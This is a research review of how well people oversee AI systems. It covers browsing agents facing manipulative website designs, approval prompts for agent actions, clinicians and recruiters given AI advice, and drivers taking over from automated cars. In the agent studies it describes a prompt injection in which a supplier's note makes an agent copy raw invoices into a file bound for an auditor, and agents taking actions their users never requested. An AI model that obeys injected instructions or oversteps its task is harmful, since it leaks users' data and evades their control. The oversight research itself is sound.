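An agent that browses the web also encounters pages designed to mislead. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, doing the other eight. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal.

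With 10 of the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation more often when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. For the pre-ticked box, the share who avoided it rose from 33% to 80%. With four designs, everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. With the other two, people avoided it less often when supervising. One of these was a site that falsely implied users had to register, where avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. Tang and colleagues describe the results as an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, but that count includes the four ties.

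It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the supervisors. When Tang and colleagues had earlier run Operator on the same websites without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user at the other five. With a supervisor, avoidance was between 91% and 100% for those 11, but between 25% and 82% for the other five. If the recordings matched the earlier runs, most of the failures occurred where the agent left the decision to a person. Failures also occurred when Yan's automated reviewer referred overreach to participants.

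Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent made a choice, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons.

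Only about 11 people saw each website in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough. The scoring also favoured caution because skipping a task counted as avoiding the manipulation. Participants often skipped tasks when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

### Prompts that show more

The experiments described so far did not vary the content of the prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) did, using requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name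 is unremarkable. The request is wrong only because the agent put the raw invoices in the file several steps earlier.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but linked them in one statement, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to an auditor.

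| Prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

People became stricter as the prompts showed more, but they also became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Their d′, which measures this ability, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the stated consequence. People shown the stated consequence refused 14.2% of the legitimate requests and caught 76% of the unsafe ones. If people shown the short description had become strict enough to refuse the same share of legitimate requests, but no better at telling the two apart, they would have caught about 57% of the unsafe ones.

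Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The effect of linking them is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the facts linked than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two prompts.

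The statements in this experiment were always correct. In a separate test, the software meant to produce them identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reached no verdict on six. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people would notice a wrong or missing statement. The misleading green ticks in the Microsoft study are a reason to test this before relying on such a display.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

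| Experiment | What people saw | Requests they should have refused | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A command | 1 per session | 14% | Unknown |
| Yan, approval of every action | A plain description | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, shortest prompt | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | The action, its history and its effect | 6 of 12 | 76% | 14% |

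No experiment has varied all the likely causes separately, but the wording of the prompt is clearly one. When Hossain and colleagues changed only the prompt, the catch rate rose from 45% to 76%. Yan's participants read descriptions such as "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers had to work out what a command would do. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative prompts in 31 of their 290 reports of coding agents misusing files. In one report, the prompt showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

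People are also more likely to refuse an action that is plainly harmful, but only if they read and understand the prompt. Among Yan's participants who decided on every action, 79% refused to let the assistant announce their trip publicly, while only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, yet they had the lowest catch rate of all. A person who doesn't read the prompt can't tell a command that deletes everything from one that lists files.

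The number of prompts probably widened the gap. Participants answered at most 18 in Yan's study and 12 in the study by Hossain and colleagues, so neither group reached the point where Anthropic's testers were refusing only 5%. But the testers refused just 17% even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the main explanation.

The task may matter more. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish, and each prompt interrupted it. A programmer using an agent at work is in much the same position as those testers, while someone whose only job is to review requests is closer to Yan's participants.

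Dangerous requests were also much rarer in Anthropic's test. A sensible person is more lenient when danger is rare, like the operator placed behind an automated reviewer, and the effect can be very large. Suppose Yan's participants used the best threshold for refusing requests when 7 of 18 are overreach. If only one in 50 were overreach, and each kind of mistake did as much harm as before, people of the same ability using the best threshold would catch about 5% of the overreach and refuse almost no legitimate requests. Real people may not adjust that far, but an experiment in which half the requests are unsafe probably overstates the share of unsafe requests that the same people would catch at work.

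## Experiments on professionals who receive AI advice

Doctors, recruiters and bank staff often get advice from propose-only systems, so a wrong suggestion does harm only if the professional adopts it. In experiments, trained professionals adopted many wrong suggestions and also rejected a good deal of correct advice.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The bias can cause *errors of commission*, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and *errors of omission*, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

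Suppose a doctor uses software to detect heart murmurs. If the software reports a murmur in a healthy child, and the doctor orders more tests although the heart sounds normal, that is an error of commission. If the software misses a real murmur and the doctor does not listen closely, that is an error of omission. Carefully investigating every alarm can correct the first kind of mistake but not the second, because the software raises no alarm when it misses a murmur.

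A doctor who makes a mistake with an AI's help might have made the same mistake alone. To establish automation bias, researchers need to know how the same people, or similar ones, perform without the advice.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known medical experiment lacks that comparison. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

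| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column slightly understates how often the radiologists rejected wrong suggestions, because someone who rejected one could still pick another wrong category. The other column shows that the radiologists chose a different category about a fifth of the time even when the suggestion was right.

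The gap between the columns is too large to be due to chance, but it does not measure what happens in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. The advice was also wrong in 30% of the main set, and a product that was wrong that often would probably not stay in use. With a more accurate product, radiologists would have fewer wrong suggestions to catch, but they would also have more reason to trust each one.

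A later experiment did compare readings with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice. On the scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment may have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers. The results of both experiments suggest that expertise protects against wrong advice, but they differ on how much.

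### An AI that stops working

In those experiments, the AI was about as reliable at the end as the radiologists had reason to expect from the start of the main set. A harder test is a system that works well and then fails. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians first read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had scripted its answers to become less reliable every ten recordings. In the last ten, every answer was wrong, and the picture of the sound wave came from a different recording than the sound.

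| Stage | AI's accuracy | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians alone |
| 3 | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians alone |
| 4 | 0% | 58%, still worse than physicians alone |

In the last stage, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians' accuracy of 58% is also the share of wrong answers they rejected. They accepted the other 42%. Anyone who had realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing its answer each time.

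After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. The other 30 did not report one, even though they had just received ten wrong answers in a row.

Some arithmetic suggests why the decline is hard for one physician to notice. A physician who is right 80% of the time alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings, then on about four, five and eight. The change is small until the last stage, and any disagreement could mean that either the AI or the physician is wrong. The participants seem to have doubted themselves more than the AI. Half of them gave an answer before seeing the AI's, and their confidence in those first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI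 did, although the answers did not become significantly less accurate. Across all the participants, trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Because unaided accuracy stayed steady, tiredness or harder recordings are also unlikely to explain the whole drop. The experiment has more important limits. Eighteen of the participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, although Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience. A real malfunction might also be intermittent or subtler than a fall to zero. The participants could not examine a patient or see other test results, which might have contradicted the AI in a clinic.

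### Fair and unfair advice about applicants

An employer can choose a competent applicant and still discriminate, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge a hiring decision. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human decision-makers correct an AI that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

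The experiment began with 528 members of the public, who acted as the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. For each applicant they saw gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at the sums or how much that applicant had repaid.

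Gaudeul and colleagues randomly assigned the professionals to decide alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans.

The professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

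The advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those advised by the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those advised by the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI's advice also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair AI's advice did not remove the nationality bias. A small effect on each decision can be easy for one person to ignore and still change the result for a whole group of applicants.

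Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain gender or nationality also tended to choose it, to about the same degree whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Their overrides therefore removed some of the fair AI's benefit but did not cancel the generic AI's harm.

In its summary for policymakers, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim for people in the participants' position, who earned money by picking the strongest performer and had not been given the job of catching unfair advice. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. An overseer whose employer rewarded fair outcomes might behave differently.

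The interviewees also had little basis for their overrides. They valued their ability to judge an applicant's particular situation, but in the experiment they saw no facts that the generic AI lacked. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. The advantage may be smaller with a real hiring tool, because both AIs were trained on data from the same 528 people.

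Participants in another experiment followed biased advice more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 kinds of job. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations, even when that bias was moderate. The participants were not necessarily recruiters, which may explain part of the difference. In both experiments, the AI's bias affected the result even though a person made the final choice.

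### When people and AI do better together

Experiments differ in their tasks and participants, so it helps to look at many together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed the 106 experiments mentioned earlier, which came from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

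Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched the literature and extracted results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The differences below are in standard deviations (Hedges' g), and a positive number means the combination did better.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
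|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI advice usually helped people, but people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second comparison is demanding because the better performer is chosen after the results are known, so its score includes some good luck. In the 2026 analysis, this comparison draws on only 54 experiments, and removing the outliers shrinks the loss to 0.20. The analysis's own checks of the AI agents covered only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, two largely separate bodies of research have produced similar findings.

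The average in the 2024 analysis combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In one task, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, people classified pictures of birds. The AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

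If people and the AI made unrelated mistakes, someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People judging birds came close to that limit, but people judging reviews did worse than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong, although the experiments did not test this explanation directly.

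When deciding whether to give a person a veto over an AI, the relevant comparison is with the AI alone. Where the AI was stronger than the person, the veto made results worse on average. But these studies measure average performance, and a veto that lowers accuracy can still be worth having if it stops a rare disaster, as in the earlier worked example. We cannot tell from the meta-analyses how often that happens.

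The kind of task also mattered. In the 2024 analysis, combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do when approving or refusing an AI's proposal. Combinations gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, although that gain, taken by itself, could be due to chance.

### Testing the remedies

Making people commit to their own answer before they see an AI's is meant to keep the AI's answer from swaying them. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing* technique. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of the physicians in their study to classify each heart sound alone, see the AI's answer, and then revise their own if they wished. The rest saw the AI's answer from the start.

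Judging first did not help overall. In the last stage, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points, so judging first may have made no difference in that stage, but a large benefit is unlikely. The AI was always wrong by then, so every physician who judged first and then switched to its answer gave up a correct judgment they had formed independently, as the technique intends.

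Those first answers could help a hospital detect a faulty AI. As in In-Mind's example, a physician with 80% accuracy would disagree with a 90% accurate AI about 26 times in 100, and with a 60% accurate AI about 44 times. One doctor with ten cases could not tell the two AIs apart, but a hospital that pooled ten doctors' first answers easily could. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction, because they can follow the system's results across many patients. Such monitoring would not protect the first patients affected, and the experiment did not test it.

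In the 2024 meta-analysis, experiments that displayed the AI's confidence did not have significantly better results than experiments without that display. Showing the AI's uncertainty has been a popular idea. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch proposed it after the mammography experiment, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Confidence scores can help only if they are lower when the AI is wrong, and a system that has broken without anyone noticing may give its wrong answers high scores.

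The evidence on warnings is weaker. Gaudeul and colleagues told everyone who used the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' choices still shifted towards men. No group used the same AI without a warning, so the warning may have reduced the effect without removing it. A general warning gives people a reason to be suspicious but does not help them identify which recommendations to override. The interviewed professionals asked for more specific guidance on what to look for when making that decision.

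None of these experiments tested training. The protection that experience gave the radiologists is encouraging, but years of reading scans differ from a course on an AI system's weaknesses. Experienced radiologists may simply have known the right answer more often. Schlicker and colleagues propose trying training that tells physicians exactly what their role as overseers is.

A more promising change is for the person and the AI to divide the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks, instead of both making the same decision. Combinations that did this performed better in the 2026 meta-analysis. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments of this kind, too few to be sure of a benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the newer result is exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

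### When the override is the mistake

In the first stage of the heart-sound experiment, physicians rejected the AI's answers too often, whereas the problem in the experiments discussed so far was mostly accepting them too often. The physicians scored 81% using their own judgment and would have scored 90% by accepting every answer. The published averages imply that they rejected between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how often they caught its single error. Later, the same physicians accepted many wrong answers. Telling them to trust the AI either more or less would have made one of these problems worse. They needed greater sensitivity, meaning a better ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, rather than a different threshold for accepting answers.

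Cardiologists can also reject correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 ultrasound examinations, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed heart valve. Without help, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI gave a high probability of severe disease in every such case, but the misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when the cardiologists had its help. Most of the errors were in patients whose pressure readings were lower than usual for a severely narrowed valve.

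The AI still helped the cardiologists read the examinations faster and more consistently. Always following it would also have had drawbacks, since it flagged some patients with only moderate disease. But missing a severe case can delay treatment, and the cardiologists missed some severe cases that the AI had flagged.

Overriding an AI can do more harm as the AI improves. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions about a simulated patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time and generalist physicians with reference materials 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

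If physicians working alone and the AI make unrelated mistakes, only the physician would be right in about 6 of every 100 hard cases, and only the AI in about 53. A physician who always preferred their own answer would therefore replace nearly nine correct diagnoses for each wrong one they corrected. For the emergency cases, the ratio is almost five to one. If the same cases are hard for both, the ratios are even higher.

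The published comparison was between the AI and physicians who had not seen its answer, so this calculation describes a careless policy and is not a finding about doctors. A physician who sees a surprising diagnosis can check it before deciding. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* adds that the comparison did not include specialists and medical teams, who usually handle such cases. Real patients also provide evidence that a simulation leaves out, such as how ill they look. But the AI's advantage does not depend on Microsoft's elaborate system, since GPT-5 alone reached 78.9% on the hard cases with a short prompt.

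In war, a wrong decision either way can kill, and there is little time to check. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that a last-moment human override is least reliable where people most want it. He imagines soldiers in a combat zone who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. The van may carry explosives or a family. The usual view is that only a human can weigh the context, such as how the van moves and what is normal in the area.

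Santoro replies that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, he argues, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to kill someone. He answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for any model by saying that a situation too new for the model is probably also too new for a tired operator with seconds to decide. He adds that commanders should settle the balance between missed threats and dead civilians in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement. In signal detection terms, he wants the institution to set the threshold so that it does not vary with each operator's nerves.

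The essay offers no data, and its conclusion depends on the operator having no more information than the system, as Santoro himself says. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study were nearly in that position, and most would have earned more by not overriding. But a soldier who has just heard on the radio that a family is leaving the area in a white van has information that the system lacks. A model could in principle be built to use that kind of cue, but that doesn't mean it has received this one. The dilemma also treats a wrong shot and a missed threat as the same type of error, to be balanced in advance, though the operator may be able to hold fire and look again. An operator who can refuse to shoot but can't order a strike that the system advises against can prevent some wrong shots, but more threats will be missed.

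Santoro would keep people involved, but have them watch for signs that the whole system is failing, with the help of monitoring technology, and step in then instead of second-guessing single decisions. The heart-sound experiment suggests that people may do this poorly. Only six of 48 physicians reported unprompted that their AI had deteriorated, and they were not working in combat. Software that tracks errors across many operators might detect a failure sooner, but someone would still have to believe its alarm.

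## Simulator and test-track studies of taking over control

A driver whose car stops steering itself may have only seconds to respond, while a physician who doubts an AI's answer can replay the heart sound. Researchers have studied driver takeovers in more than a hundred experiments, mostly in driving simulators.

The driver's job depends on the type of automation. With *partial automation* (level 2 on the industry's standard scale), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and intervene without waiting for a warning. With *conditional automation* (level 3), the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a *takeover request*, an alert to resume control.

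### Why a passive monitor loses track

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving what is relevant, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. For example, a driver may see brake lights, realise that the gap to the car ahead is closing, and expect a crash in four seconds unless someone brakes.

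People who drive manually have to keep this picture up to date because they steer by it, and they soon see their mistakes in the car's position. Someone who only monitors the automation gets no such correction, because wrong predictions and looking away have no consequences as long as the automation works. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies from aviation and other fields that found more automation improved routine performance but left operators less able to recover when something went wrong.

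People supervising a self-driving car can quickly stop paying attention. In the first of three test-track experiments, Victor and colleagues asked 30 people to supervise a car that drove itself for half an hour. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when an obstacle appeared and the car braked by itself.

Automation also delays drivers' responses to hazards. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with level 2 automation than in manual driving, and had less time left before a collision.

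### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants; the largest earlier review covered 25. They measured takeover time from the takeover request, or from the event that called for a takeover, to when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

Across 520 average times from these studies, the mean was 2.72 seconds and the standard deviation 1.45 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Comparisons within studies show what made the difference:

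| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Doing a hands-free visual task | +0.29 seconds |
| Having eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Having more time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Getting a takeover request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Getting a sound or vibration instead of only a visual alert | −1.41 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 seconds |

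The figures for closed eyes and for the form of the alert each come from five or fewer studies. Alerts that also indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers react faster, though they might help them choose a better response.

Drivers who had more time used it, for example to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones, so a fast takeover may reflect danger rather than skill. A newer review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, also found that faster takeovers went with harsher braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and somewhat more crashes. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, it found that urgent requests went with takeovers that were 37% longer. The two reviews may have defined urgency differently, and both found that drivers took longer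 when they had more time.

The mean of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take. The standard deviation measures variation between the averages rather than between individual drivers, and the averages usually leave out drivers who never responded. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment on non-urgent takeovers in which individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Nearly all the conditions included a takeover request, so the results provide little evidence about automation that fails without warning.

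### From the first touch to a stable response

A driver may touch the wheel before regaining control of the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) distinguishes the moment when the driver's hands return to the wheel from the first deliberate input. Experimenters usually record a deliberate input when the wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Drivers take about the same time to return their hands to the wheel in different situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Detecting hands on the wheel is therefore poor evidence that the driver knows what to do.

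Even after a driver deliberately intervenes, recovery takes time. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and analysed the 6,206 that did not lead into a planned manoeuvre such as a turn. They tracked the *time to collision*, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is shrinking. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. They estimate that half of these conflicts were resolved within about 2.1 seconds, but that about a quarter lasted more than five.

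These drivers did not necessarily respond badly, because the time to collision can fall at first even when a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is four seconds. By Wang and Zhou's formula, this time starts to rise only when the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which here is 2.5 m/s². Steady braking at 2 m/s² would still avoid the crash with 15 metres to spare. The dataset also contains only drivers who took over, so it cannot show how often drivers fail to.

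### How far the car travels

A car covers 19.4 metres a second at 70 km/h and 33.3 metres a second at 120 km/h. The distances below are for a car travelling at a constant speed.

| | Time | Distance at 70 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takeover in urgent situations | 2.25 seconds | 44 metres | 75 metres |
| Average takeover overall | 2.72 seconds | 53 metres | 91 metres |
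| Average takeover with a handheld device | 3.61 seconds | 70 metres | 120 metres |
| Average recommended warning | 8.65 seconds | 168 metres | 288 metres |

The last row comes from Liang and colleagues, who compared the warning times that ten studies recommended with the takeover times those studies measured. Takeovers averaged 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warnings left another 6.00 seconds to complete the manoeuvre. This margin is only a rough guide, because eight of the ten studies recommended the longest warning they had tested or a longer one. It still suggests that the seven-second warning common in experiments is often too short. But drivers may dismiss a much earlier warning as a false alarm.

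Suppose a driver at 70 km/h first sees an obstacle 60 metres ahead. After a takeover of average length, the car is seven metres from the obstacle. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres, so only a driver who brakes within 1.7 seconds can stop in time. A slower driver has to steer around the obstacle.

### The Volvo experiment

Victor and colleagues' other two experiments put drivers in nearly this position. The 76 participants, all Volvo employees, supervised a car that followed another at up to 70 km/h on a test track. After half an hour, the lead car swerved and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane, about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 drivers (28%; 95% confidence interval about 19% to 39%) hit the object.

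The researchers had told all the drivers to supervise continuously and to intervene when necessary. Sixty of them had also received training, including videos, that explained that the car did not detect objects on the road. Reminders to pay attention kept drivers' eyes on the road far better than in the first experiment, but did not prevent the crashes.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video to time each driver's reactions. The object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, then the lead car hid it again. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road in the last two seconds. Yet of those who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

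Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help them avoid the object or steer earlier. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it hit the object (30%), compared with 12 of the other 46 (26%).

The drivers' expectations explain more about who crashed. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. One had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would avoid the bag. But expectations don't fully explain the outcome, since 74% of the drivers who avoided the object had also expected the car to act or been unsure whether it would.

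All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust in the car, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. High-trust drivers typically began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, and low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds before. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers.

Most of these drivers could see the object and had the authority and means to avoid it. Those who crashed mostly did not realize in time that the car would not avoid it for them. In signal detection terms, a driver who trusts the car needs more evidence before intervening, and waiting for it uses up the little time available.

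One earlier failure did not correct this. In one of the two experiments, the car had drifted towards the next lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared, and 6 of the 16 drivers had not intervened. Five of the 16 later hit the bag, about the same share as in the other experiment.

The experiment is good evidence that an operator can watch a danger approach and still not intervene, but the 28% is not an estimate for real roads. The track was empty, researchers sat in the back, and some drivers said that hitting the object would probably have been harmless. Nobody drove the same course manually for comparison. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers must either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. Their training tried to make this unmistakable and did not fully succeed, which strengthens the case for not relying on the driver.

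### Returning to a safe state

A system relies less on the driver if it can bring itself to safety when the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. John McDermid, writing for the University of York, calls the goal a *minimum risk state*. For a car, this may mean slowing down and stopping at the side of the road, which takes a few tens of seconds.

This works only if the system detects a situation it cannot handle. The Volvo test car did not react to the bag, so nothing would have triggered it to pull over. The operator in the fatal 2018 Uber test drive also got no useful warning.

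The system must also keep working until it reaches the safe state. McDermid considers this harder to guarantee than an automatic off switch, because engineers have to show that the system stays safe despite faults, including faults in the AI. A car that has lost a camera still has to reach the roadside, because stopping in a fast lane could cause a crash.

Some systems cannot quickly reach a safe state. A ship may need several days to reach port, although it can sometimes hold its position until a rescue crew arrives. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. Such systems need backup equipment that can carry on or people who can take over. McDermid warns that skills fade when people rarely use them. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally for this reason, according to the Straits Times column *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

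### What carries over to software agents

The takeover times do not apply directly to AI agents, since they partly measure how fast people put down a phone and reach for a wheel. An agent may also finish a harmful action before anyone looks, but designers can often make it wait, which is impossible for a car 60 metres from an obstacle. Waiting is safe when an email has not yet been sent or a file has not yet been deleted, so a permission prompt that nobody answers should expire and count as a refusal.

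Waiting is less safe in the middle of a task. An agent that has taken a shop's payment system offline for an update, or moved half of the shop's customer records to a new database, may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. For such tasks, the designer should provide a way to undo the completed steps or have the agent ask before it starts.

The Volvo drivers' misplaced expectations probably have a close parallel in software. The Straits Times column mentions the experiment when discussing office agents and military systems, and argues that people tend to trust machines even after a warning. A programmer who assumes an agent will check for a backup before deleting a database may watch the command run without intervening. The driving experiments did not test this, but they give designers a reason not to rely on a list of the agent's limitations.

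The difference between first touching the controls and completing a recovery also applies to AI agents. Clicking "stop" prevents further actions, but the operator may still have to find out what the agent changed, reset the passwords it exposed and restore the files it deleted. A test that timed only the click would underestimate how long the override takes.

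## Records of use and interviews with operators

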